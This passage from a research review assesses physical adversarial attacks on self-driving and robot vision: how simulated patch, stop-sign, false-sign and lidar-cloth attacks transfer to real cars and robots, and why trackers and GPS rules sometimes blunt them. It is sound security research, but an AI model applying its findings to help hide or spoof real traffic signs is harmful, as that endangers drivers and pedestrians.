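The most careful comparison between simulated and physical patches also comes from Yuan and Zhang. They used seven real objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed each object from many directions and converted the photographs into a three-dimensional reconstruction made of soft-edged coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from any viewpoint. For each object, they designed a patch to make an image classifier output a wrong label that they had chosen. They added the patch to the reconstruction and stuck a printed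 copy on the real object.

The team then took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position for each, and rendered the reconstruction from that position. As a baseline, they used the common shortcut of stretching the patch to match the viewing angle and pasting it over a picture of the clean scene.

The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs, the reconstructed ones in 45.96% of the renderings and the pasted ones in 51.72%. The paper defines consistency as 100% minus the difference between the simulated and physical rates, which gives 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for pasting. Those scores make the two methods look more alike than they are, because pasting overestimated success from some viewpoints and underestimated it from others:

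| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed | Reconstructed | Pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
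| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

From close up and at a steep angle, the printed patch almost never worked, yet pasting predicted a success rate of about 60%. The pasted copy keeps too much of the face-on appearance that a patch on a real surface loses at that angle. The average error across all eight rows, weighted equally, was 19 percentage points for pasting and 6 for the reconstruction.

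The reconstruction was least accurate beyond three metres, where it overstated the patch's success by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or in the estimated camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. This is a problem for driving because a car has to read most signs from well beyond three metres. At that distance, pasting understated the patch's success by 11 to 12 points. Pasting can therefore make a patch look too strong or too weak, depending on the viewpoint.

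The 99.30% figure also compares averages, so it is weak evidence about individual images. Two unrelated sets of results with these averages would agree on only about half of the images. The table is better evidence because the patch's success rate in the reconstruction rose and fell with the printed patch's across most distances and angles. But the experiment involved only one classifier and no vehicle. Each reconstruction also copied the place where the team took its photographs, so its accuracy doesn't carry over to a simulator such as CARLA, whose towns are not copies of the test site.

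### A model car and a robot arm

Liu and colleagues started with the CARLA simulator. They optimised their camouflage against four detectors at once and tested it on a simulated car from all sides, at distances of 5 to 40 metres. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence that the object was a car fell below 50%. For the physical test, they covered a 1:18 scale model car in printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. A model of this size fills as much of the picture from one metre away as a full-size car does from 18 metres, but it is much easier to cover, light and photograph than a car in traffic.

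Lee and colleagues ran their physical experiment on a full-size Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. A neural network was supposed to guide the gripper to a target, a soup can in one scene and a block in the other. The team placed a patterned cube or cylinder nearby and ran 30 trials with each object in each scene. They counted a targeted success when the gripper came within 10 cm of the patterned object and was closer to it than to anything else. This measure is stricter than counting every failure to reach the target, because a robot can miss the target for reasons unrelated to the attack.

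| Attack success rate | Simulated | Physical | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: detectors used in the design | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 |
| Liu and colleagues: convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 |
| Liu and colleagues: vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 |
| Lee and colleagues: cube, soup-can scene | 71.6% | 60.0% | 11.6 |
| Lee and colleagues: cylinder, soup-can scene | 76.2% | 73.3% | 2.9 |
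| Lee and colleagues: cube, block scene | 72.8% | 50.0% | 22.8 |
| Lee and colleagues: cylinder, block scene | 75.4% | 53.3% | 22.1 |

(Convolutional networks and vision transformers are two common designs of vision model.)

Every physical success rate is lower than the simulated one, but none is below 50%, which is ample to show a vulnerability. The simulated rates are less useful for predicting how often an attack will work physically. For the robot, they predict about 44 targeted successes in 60 trials in each scene. The robot produced 40 in the soup-can scene, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but only 31 in the block scene, which is hard to attribute to chance.

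The reasons for the drop are uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute theirs mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places they photographed. If so, a different mix of viewpoints and lighting may account for some of the ten points, and printing may have weakened the pattern less than the figures suggest. Separating the effect of printing from that of the scenes would require photographs and renderings from matching positions. Lee and colleagues blame lighting, shadows and print quality. Lighting clearly mattered in their trials, since the targeted success rate in the soup-can scene was only 37% under constantly changing light from a monitor.

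### A phone screen and a roadside cloth

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack meant to control where a car goes, rather than cause one kind of mistake in a detector or gripper. The attacker's car drives ahead of the victim and displays patches on its rear that nudge the victim's steering. A camera watches the victim, and the attacker's software switches to another patch whenever the victim strays from the attacker's chosen route. In CARLA, the attack brought each of two driving agents to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes.

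The physical test was much smaller. The victim was a DonkeyCar, a miniature robot car steered by one of the two agents running on a server. The attacking car, also a miniature, carried a phone screen. The team tested them in two indoor settings, instructing the victim to go straight while the screen showed a fixed sequence of patches. In one setting, the "left" patch produced an average steering angle of 20.5° to the left and the "right" patch 13.1° to the right, compared with 1.4° to the right without a patch. The steering responded in the intended direction 83.3% of the time in that setting and 100% in the other.

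Those percentages are higher than the 73% to 78% measured in CARLA, but the attack was not necessarily more effective in reality. The simulated victim kept trying to return to its own route, through junctions and traffic, whereas the DonkeyCar had no turns to make. The physical test is good evidence that a patch on a screen can bias this agent's steering. It did not test the paper's main claim, that an attacker who watches and corrects the victim can bring it to a chosen destination. It also did not test the effect of weather. On one simulated route, the attack fell short in 3 of 14 combinations of weather and lighting, because heavy rain blurred the patch or low sun reflected off the attacking car.

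Lao and colleagues came closest to testing in a normal driving environment. Their attack targets localisation, which is how a vehicle works out where it is. Some localisation programs align successive lidar scans by matching distinctive shapes, such as roadside objects, and the attack hides the shapes that contribute most to the match. The team first simulated this by deleting points from KITTI, a public collection of scans recorded in Germany with a 64-beam lidar. They then drove their own sensor platform, fitted with a 16-beam lidar, along a road elsewhere. They worked out which objects there mattered most to the match, covered them with cloth that absorbs the lidar's light, and repeated the drive.

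In the road test, hiding a single region increased one alignment program's position error from 0.13 m to 5.95 m. In the KITTI scans, the strongest version of the attack raised the same program's average error from 0.07 m to only 0.68 m. The two results aren't comparable because the lidars and surroundings were different, and the road figure comes from one selected pair of scans, at a place the team had picked because the program was vulnerable there. The road result shows that the effect can occur on a real road, but not how often it would.

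The team also assumed in the road test that the vehicle had no GPS. When they deleted six regions from the scans in Autoware, an open-source driving platform that did have GPS, the position error was 0.28 m at one point and 0.5 m at another, and the vehicle's estimated path gradually returned to normal. An attack can therefore transfer to a real sensor but have little effect on a vehicle that has another way to find its position.

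### The attacks that nobody publishes

The researcher's paper left out the two failed designs described in the post by Two Six Technologies. Papers about attacks usually present the version that worked, so nobody can learn how often simulated attacks transfer to the physical world by counting the published ones. Suppose that 100 attacks succeed in simulators and 40 of them also work when built. If researchers publish those 40 and 10 of the 60 failures, 80% of the published attacks will have transferred. These numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown, but even a moderate preference for publishing successes would make simulators look more reliable than they are.

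Selection also happens within a paper. A team that builds the best of many simulated patches should expect it to do somewhat worse in reality, since its high score was probably due in part to luck. A team may also choose a favourable place, as Lao and colleagues did, or demonstrate an attack only a few times. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes patches that made a physical robot fail every task the researchers tried, and mentions three trials with the patch in different positions. An attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all of three trials about 5% of the time, so a run like this could come from a much less reliable attack.

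Although the tape designs failed in the physical world, the researcher eventually found an attack with everyday items that did work, according to the post. The simulated results were therefore wrong about those designs but apparently correct in indicating a weakness. Published transfer rates measure whether individual attacks still work outside the simulator, and a system can be vulnerable even if the attack that first suggested the vulnerability fails there.

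To avoid selection, researchers can decide which attacks to build by sampling them, including some that failed in the simulator. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, did this with a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track by camera. They searched for patches of visual noise that would make it leave the track in a simulator. From 600 candidates they picked 60 to try on the real robot, half of which had driven the simulated robot off the track and half of which had not. Each candidate had two simulated runs and one real one, which gives 120 comparisons:

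| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real robot left the track with 43 of the 60 candidates, or 72%. When the simulated robot left the track, the real one did too in 95% of comparisons, which multiplies the odds that the real robot would leave the track by about 7.6. When the simulated robot stayed on the track, the real one left it in 47% of comparisons, which divides those odds by about 2.8. In this experiment, an attack's success in the simulator was therefore more informative than its failure.

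The 95% is probably higher than one could expect from a printed patch. The noise was applied directly to the camera image, so nobody had to build anything, and the problems that ruined the tape designs could not arise. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which made it easier for the robot to leave the track for any reason. That would have turned some false alarms into apparent confirmations and added to the 28 failures that the simulator missed.

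### What makes a simulated success stronger evidence

Success across a wide range of distances, angles and lighting is better evidence that an attack will work in the physical world than a high score from one viewpoint, because it doesn't depend on the simulator getting any one condition exactly right. Studies should report success rates for each viewpoint, with the untouched object as a control, because an overall average can hide errors as large as the 60 points pasting was off by at steep angles.

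Testing an attack with a different renderer from the one used to design it guards against rendering errors. Lee and colleagues designed their patterned objects with a differentiable renderer and scored them with the robot simulator's standard renderer, so the simulated success could not have depended only on a quirk of the first. Testing in a fully separate simulator would be a stricter check, unless that simulator also left out the shadows and curves that made the tape attack fail.

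Knowing why an attack works also helps in judging whether it will work in the physical world. The cloth used by Lao and colleagues absorbs the laser light, so little returns to the sensor and the covered object nearly vanishes from the scan. Anyone with a lidar and a piece of the cloth can check this without relying on the simulation. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), the attack places boxes to block a robot arm's paths to its goal. Both in simulation and on a real arm, the arm sometimes still found an awkward way through with one box, but found none with enough boxes. The explanation is geometric, so a simulator only has to get the positions and sizes of the boxes right. Nobody has a comparable explanation for most optimised patches, so it is hard to say which details of the pattern matter, or whether a printer and a camera will preserve them.

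A successful real trial is stronger evidence than any of these, because once the attack has worked on a real system that behaves normally without it, the simulator's accuracy no longer matters. A single failed trial is less decisive. An attack that works 60% of the time, like the patterned cube in the soup-can scene, would fail one trial 40% of the time, but five in a row only about 1% of the time. Teams can therefore learn a lot from a few trials, provided they report the failures.

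A physical trial proves a vulnerability only in the system it tests. A DonkeyCar that turns towards the wrong side of a room when attacked is vulnerable, and so is a detector that overlooks a model car. Applying either result to a commercial self-driving car means assuming that the car's software has the same weakness and that its other sensors and safeguards don't compensate for it. The trial removes much of the doubt about whether an attack still works with real printing, light and cameras, but it doesn't test those assumptions.

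## Does an attack that fools the perception model change what the car does?

A printed patch that causes a detection error with a real camera does no harm unless the car acts on the error. Several stages of software sit between the detector and the brakes, and engineers designed some of them to cope with detection errors. In a 2023 experiment, altered stop signs went undetected up to 71% of the time, yet the simulated car never ran one. After the same researchers redesigned the attacks, the car began to run the signs.

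### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A detector examines one camera frame at a time. Its output goes to a tracker, a program that links detections from successive frames into a single object with a position and a speed. According to Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a typical tracker starts tracking an object only after the detector has found it in $H$ frames in a row, which filters out brief false detections. It drops the object only after $R$ frames in a row without a matching detection. During a gap, it predicts the object's position from its earlier motion. For a camera that takes 30 frames per second, the recommended settings are $H = 6$ and $R = 60$.

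With these settings, an attack has to hide a tracked stop sign for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds, before the tracker drops it. If the attack succeeds in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others, it hides the sign throughout a given two-second stretch with probability $p^{60}$. That is 0.2% when $p$ is 90%, and only 30% when $p$ is 98%. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, which no published attack had reached at the time. The formula somewhat underestimates the attacker's chances, because consecutive frames look alike and successes tend to come in runs.

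The planner schedules a stop for any stop sign on the tracker's list, and the controller applies the brakes. A car travelling at speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With hard braking of 6 m/s², that is about 10 m at 25 mph, 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph. The attack matters most before the car reaches this point. Any closer to the sign, the car is usually either stopping already or unable to stop in time.

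The tracker keeps a sign for two seconds after the detector loses it, so the attack has to start working farther from the sign. At 35 mph, the car covers 31 m in that time. If the detector can recognise the sign from far away, the attack has to start hiding it about 52 m out. If the detector normally recognises the sign only at 30 m, the attack has to stop the tracker from picking it up at all.

Trackers can also make an attack more effective. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that makes the detector report an object slightly out of place, so that the tracker infers false motion and keeps projecting it forward after the detections return to normal. In 20 recorded driving clips, fooling two or three frames was enough on average. When they attacked three frames, the method succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. They tested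 it on altered recordings, not a moving car, but the result means that a low share of fooled frames does not prove that a car is safe.

An attack's success rate against a detector is therefore not enough to tell whether the car is vulnerable. Few researchers had tested whole systems when Shen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022. Only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection included a system-level test, whereas every attack paper in a comparable survey of drone security did.

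### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues set out to measure the difference in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They tested three published designs for hiding stop signs on four object detectors, in five pairings of design and detector. None of the designs had code available, so the team rebuilt two and used images supplied by the creators of the third. One rebuilt attack succeeded in 61.0% of frames at short range, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

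The team printed full-size signs instead of relying on a simulator to draw the patches. They stood the signs beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided this range into nine bands, ran at least 400 frames from each band through the detectors, and recorded how often each detector found the sign.

They then fed these detection rates into SVL, a simulator for testing complete driving software. SVL supplied the sign's true position, and a program randomly kept or discarded each detection based on the rate measured at that distance. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of the real frames from some distance, the program discarded 60% of the simulated detections there. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving platform and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance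 system. The car made ten approaches at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, starting from random positions.

None of the attacks caused a stop-sign violation at any of the three speeds, although their component-level success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2% and averaged about 45%. With only ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 30%, by the bound given earlier. But the researchers also found out why the attacks failed, which makes the result more convincing than the number of runs alone. The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking point. At 30 mph, for example, the car had to brake about 15 m from the sign, and between 15 and 20 m, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

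The attack with the 71.2% success rate was also much weaker than that figure suggests. Its victim was a detector called YOLOv2. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv2 found each sign, including the redesigned version that the team made later:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 34.2% |
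| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 12.0% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 20 to 45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less | 0% |

Beyond 20 m, which covers five of the nine distance bands, YOLOv2 could not find even an unaltered stop sign, so nearly every frame counted as a success for the attack. Averaged over all nine bands, the detector missed the altered sign 71.2% of the time and the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time. Between 10 and 20 m, where a car travelling at 25 mph has to decide to brake, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. For this pairing, the difference between component-level success and the car's behaviour came largely from how the researchers calculated success, and the tracker had little to correct.

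Shen and colleagues got a similar result a year earlier with simulated signs. They tested three attacks at 10 to 30 mph in various weather and lighting conditions. Two never caused a violation, although both fooled the detector in every frame of their best 50-frame stretch at 10 mph. The third worked only at 10 mph, because the slow approach gave it enough consecutive frames to make the tracker drop the sign. They too concluded that the tracker was the main reason the attacks failed.

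### The same test with a better attack

Wang and colleagues suspected that the original attacks were aimed at the wrong frames, so they didn't conclude that cars were safe from altered stop signs. The original designers had given equal weight to a wide range of apparent sign sizes, including some seen only when the car is too close to stop. The new method, SysAdv, concentrates on the distances at which a missed detection can still change the car's decision. The team printed the new signs, filmed them in the same way and repeated the simulation with the same driving software.

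| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. This average excludes speeds at which the car also ran an unaltered sign, and the 10% result needed a further adjustment to the pattern. For YOLOv2, violations went from none to all ten runs, while the overall component-level success rate rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%. That overall rate averages over all distances, which hides most of the improvement between 5 and 20 m, the range that mattered for this detector, where success rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

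The original attacks therefore failed more because of their own limitations than because the car was robust. If the team had stopped after the first experiment, they could have reported zero violations with a plausible explanation, and a reader might have concluded that tracking makes cars robust to altered stop signs. That conclusion would have been wrong even for the same software in the same simulator. In the probability model described earlier, $s$, the chance that the search finds a weakness, was low for the original attacks.

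Even the original attacks could succeed if the car's settings were different. At 35 mph, the original YOLOv5 attack caused no violations under any of three tracker settings when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The car needs 36 m to stop at that deceleration, but the attack hid the sign in at least 96% of frames from beyond 30 m, so by the time the detector found the sign reliably, it was often too late to stop at that rate.

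Existing attacks had failed to change what this car did at stop signs, but at least one could already make it hit a pedestrian. The team tested a patterned T-shirt that other researchers had designed to hide its wearer from detectors. With the original pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. With SysAdv, the rate was about 82%.

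SysAdv shows that the simulated car was vulnerable, but does not establish that a real one is. The attacker knew the detector's internals, and the car relied on its camera to find the sign. A car that also consulted a map of stop signs could stop at one its camera had missed. The researchers did not determine whether the attacks would work on a complete vehicle on the road, and named commercial cars as an important next test.

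### Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

The stop-sign study's lead author, Ningfei Wang, also led a test of commercial systems. UC Irvine (2025) described it as the first large-scale evaluation of traffic-sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The team tested four vehicle models outdoors with the same three attack designs. Because manufacturers keep their detectors secret, the team used academic models as surrogates.

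Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than earlier papers had reported for academic detectors. Some had a 100% success rate against the sign recognition in certain cars but did not generalise to other vehicle models and types of sign. The study shows that some commercial sign-recognition functions are vulnerable, but it provides little evidence that most are vulnerable to these particular patterns.

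One likely reason for the low success rate is that patterns optimised for an academic detector often fail on a different one. Another is spatial memorisation, the team's name for a feature it found to be common in commercial systems. Once the software has recognised a sign, it remembers it until the car has passed, so hiding the sign again for a few seconds makes no difference. An ordinary tracker would drop the sign after a fixed number of missed frames.

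This affects hiding a real sign and creating a false one in opposite ways. Suppose the software has $n$ separate moments at which it could detect a sign as the car approaches. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed at every one of them. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

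With ten moments, the results are:

| Success per moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each moment keeps it hidden for the whole approach only about 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the detector 10% of the time at each moment is detected at least once on about 65% of approaches. Per-moment rates alone therefore make the first attack look much stronger, although the second is nearly twice as likely to achieve its goal.

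In practice, an attack's results at different detection moments are partly correlated, which makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to create a false one. If each attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the 90% attack would hide the sign on 90% of approaches and the 10% attack would create a false sign on only 10%. The true figures lie between these and the figures in the table. A car may also require several detections before it registers a sign, which would make false signs harder to create.

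The number of moments that count depends on the claim as well. All ten count if the claim is that the sign never shows up on the dashboard. If the claim is that the car fails to stop, only the moments before the braking point count, because a detection two metres before the line comes too late. If five of the ten moments come before that point, an attack with a 90% chance of success at each moment makes the car miss its chance to brake about 59% of the time, even though the sign often appears on the dashboard later.

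Wang said that spatial memorisation made spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". The university's announcement emphasised this danger and mentioned how many rides Waymo's driverless taxis provide, although the study was about sign recognition in consumer cars. Someone who read only the announcement would probably not guess that the attacks succeeded much less often than expected.

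Later work suggests that the low success rate should not be too reassuring. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs that look more like advertisements or street art. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials on two commercial cars from leading brands. On one detector at night, it created a false stop sign in only 47.8% of frames, but according to the paper, even that rate can be enough for a system with spatial memorisation to register the sign every time. If the system had ten independent chances to detect the sign, each with a 47.8% success rate, it would detect it at least once on more than 99.8% of approaches.

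In the CARLA simulator, the new attack caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while the older attacks caused none. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to distance. In their physical tests, one of the older attacks fooled a detector only from about 15 m, but the new one worked from as far as 30 m, which gave the car time to respond. As with SysAdv, someone who tested only the older attacks would have found no effect on driving and missed the weakness.

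In the tests on the two commercial cars, however, a researcher in the back seat counted a success when the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central display, whether or not the car braked. These tests are good evidence about the sign-recognition system as a whole, including its memory, but the evidence that a false sign stops a car came from the simulator.

### Driving software without a separate tracker

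Some newer driving software replaces the chain of detector, tracker and planner with a single neural network that turns camera images into a planned path, so the calculations about tracker memory don't apply directly to it. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches against these planners on recorded drives from NAVSIM, a public benchmark. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In a single recorded drive, its collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but it never left the road or drove the wrong way. The test was open-loop, so it measured dangerous plans but didn't show whether the car would have corrected them a moment later.

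How much a perception error affects the car's driving depends on the software between the model and the wheels. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites the failure of the stop-sign attacks as a reason to test whole vehicles. In the study's small robot cars, a simple controller converts the network's output almost directly into steering, and lane lines from a projector caused large steering errors. Wong and colleagues found that in some simulated driving agents, controllers and GPS-based rules overrode a fooled model.

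A tracker does not stop every error either. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examined cars that share sensor data, with an attacker sending false data from one of them. The attack was not physical, but the victim car ran a full chain of detection, tracking, prediction and cruise control in CARLA. It braked needlessly on 9 of 12 simulated roads where it had driven normally without the attack, losing an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. Trackers are good at filtering out errors that come and go between frames, but they are much less useful against a false object that moves plausibly from one frame to the next.

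Closed-loop tests of end-to-end driving are still rare, according to *AD²*, and their results can be hard to interpret. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that generate written reasoning along with a planned path, and found that the error in the plan did not reliably indicate how dangerous the resulting drive would be. Some kinds of incident became less common under attack. A car that was already driving badly might swerve off course and avoid one accident but cause another. One model left the road so often without an attack that it was difficult to tell how much the attack had contributed. System-level tests therefore need unattacked control runs, as detector tests do, and must count every kind of incident, because an attack may prevent the kind that the researchers chose to measure.

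## When no attack is found, is the system strong or the search weak?

When a patch has no effect on a simulated car, either the car has resisted a good patch or the team has designed a bad one. The original stop-sign attacks, which SysAdv improved on, were badly designed. A team can fail to find a working attack even in a simulator that is able to show one.

In their study of driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, Wong and colleagues sometimes found no attack because the agent was strong and sometimes because the search was weak. They ran enough extra experiments to tell which explanation applied in most cases.

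### A patch that failed until its colours were right

The three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, use ordinary cameras and no lidar. With no patch, each could drive the two chosen stretches of a simulated town, a straight road and a right turn, without an infraction. The team first tried to make the cars stop on the straight road.

The team compared four drives with TCP: one without a patch, one past random noise, one past a patch optimised without correcting for lighting, and one past a patch optimised with the correction. Only the corrected patch stopped the car, and three trials gave the same result. Corrected patches also stopped NEAT and Rails. If the team had given up after the uncorrected patch, they could have reported that patches on the road do not affect TCP.

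Repeating the uncorrected test would not have exposed the mistake. If an attack fails in all three of three independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Simulated drives that start from the same conditions may also be nearly identical, in which case three drives provide little more evidence than one.

The problem was that CARLA's daylight bleaches a patch, so the camera records paler colours than the program optimised. Wong and colleagues explored modelling this effect, but in the end they switched off the lighting for the patch, which then appeared in its own colours as though it glowed. During optimisation, they also varied the patch's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 10%, and blurred it to imitate a distant object in a low-resolution image.

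The result shows that all three simulated agents have a weakness and that the uncorrected search missed it in TCP. It is weaker evidence that a printed patch would stop a car, because the sun lights a printed patch like everything else on the road. A stricter test would leave the lighting on and optimise the patch under it.

### Steering patches that fooled the model but not the car

The team then tried to steer TCP and NEAT off course. The patches were meant to pull the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road, and to make it drive straight on at the right turn. Every patch failed at first, but this time the search had partly succeeded. On the straight road, for example, TCP's model output a left turn, but the agent never sent a left-turn command to the wheels.

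Both agents process the model's output before acting on it. The model predicts waypoints, the points the car should pass through next. A PID controller, a standard formula for correcting the difference between a desired and an actual course, converts the waypoints into steering. Both agents also check the waypoints against GPS. If they point too far away from the next target on the route, the agent steers towards the target instead.

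The team switched the rules off to find out which part protected the car. They also ran drives with the model's output replaced by a constant turn.

| Model's output | Rules on | Rules off |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, misled by a patch | Stayed on course | Left its lane |
| NEAT, misled by a patch | Stayed on course | Stayed on course |
| Either agent, replaced with a constant turn | Stayed on course | Left its lane |

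The constant turn is the most informative test because it doesn't depend on anyone finding a good patch. At most, a patch can make the model output whatever the attacker wants. The team set the model's output directly to a constant left turn and the car still kept to its lane, so a poor patch cannot explain the result.

NEAT's result with the rules off is harder to interpret because the search may have been too weak. The patch weakened the right turn in the model's output, but the steering command barely changed, probably because of the controller. The same controller did pass on the constant turn, so a patch with a stronger or longer effect might have worked.

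An attacker might also want outputs other than a constant turn. The rule takes over when the model's output is too far from the GPS target, so an error just inside the limit would not trigger it, and on a narrow road even a small error might put the car over the line. The attacker in this study knows the model but not the rules, so cannot deliberately aim for that margin. Wong and colleagues recommend that future threat models consider attackers who know the rest of the agent. They also examined the routes in the town and found that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations, but there is no such guarantee for the others.

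This protection assumes that the attacker cannot alter the GPS readings. Given a false position, the rule itself could steer the car the wrong way. The rule also controls only the car's direction, not its speed, which would explain why it didn't prevent the stopping attacks.

### How a search misses an attack that exists

The uncorrected stopping patch failed because the images used to design it differed from the images the car saw. Researchers have made the same mistake with image classifiers. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and it kept 74% robust accuracy against an attack designed without the compression. When Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues approximated the compression during optimisation in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), the accuracy fell to 1%.

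Other searches stop too early. In the same work, the accuracy of a defence that combines several models was 48% against a ten-step attack but 0% against a hundred-step attack. The risk of stopping early is greater in driving simulators, where each step may require a complete drive, so a team has a strong incentive to stop as soon as the results look stable. Restarting from different patterns takes just as long, but without restarts a search can get stuck near a poor starting point.

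A search that follows gradients also works only if the gradients are informative. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a classifier so that its gradients are numerically unusable. Once Pintor and colleagues worked around the problem, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%. Another defence makes the loss so jagged that the gradient at any one point is a poor guide. By averaging over 2,000 random points nearby, they reduced its accuracy from 67% to 9%. Part of the original overestimate came from a flaw in the attack program, which returned the last image it had tried even if an earlier one had worked, and so discarded a success for 23% of the images. The four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks had the same flaw.

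The search may also fail because its objective is wrong. In Boloor and colleagues' right-turn experiment, for example, optimising the sum of steering angles caused few crashes. A better optimiser doesn't fix this, because it still optimises the wrong quantity.

Finally, a thorough search may cover too small an attack space. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues simulated both a lone pedestrian in a patched shirt and pedestrians who act together. A team whose threat model included only lone pedestrians would never try the joint attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down with much less effort and expertise than designing stickers requires. A claim that a detector is robust to stickers may be correct, but the car must also handle signs that are covered or missing.

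### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Researchers had a similar argument about real stop signs. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre away, a detector called YOLO found the sign in 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by one of the attacks. At 1.5 metres, the rates were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

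The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely misread them. In one case it labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames, which the team attributed mostly to low resolution and ordinary detector error. They concluded that such attacks might not be a concern in many real circumstances. A car sees a sign from many distances and could take a majority vote over the frames.

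But each attack searched for a pattern that worked in a single photograph, with no reward for patterns that also worked from further away. Lu and colleagues acknowledged another flaw. Their objective changed all of the detector's outputs at once, including the coordinates of the boxes it draws, and so wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs. They finished by asking whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

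Athalye and colleagues cited this result as a reason to develop expectation over transformation, the method of optimising over many random views. They altered 1,000 images this way, and the classifier gave each one the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of simulated views on average. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers using photographs taken under varied physical conditions, as well as computer-generated variations. Their classifier gave the sign the chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

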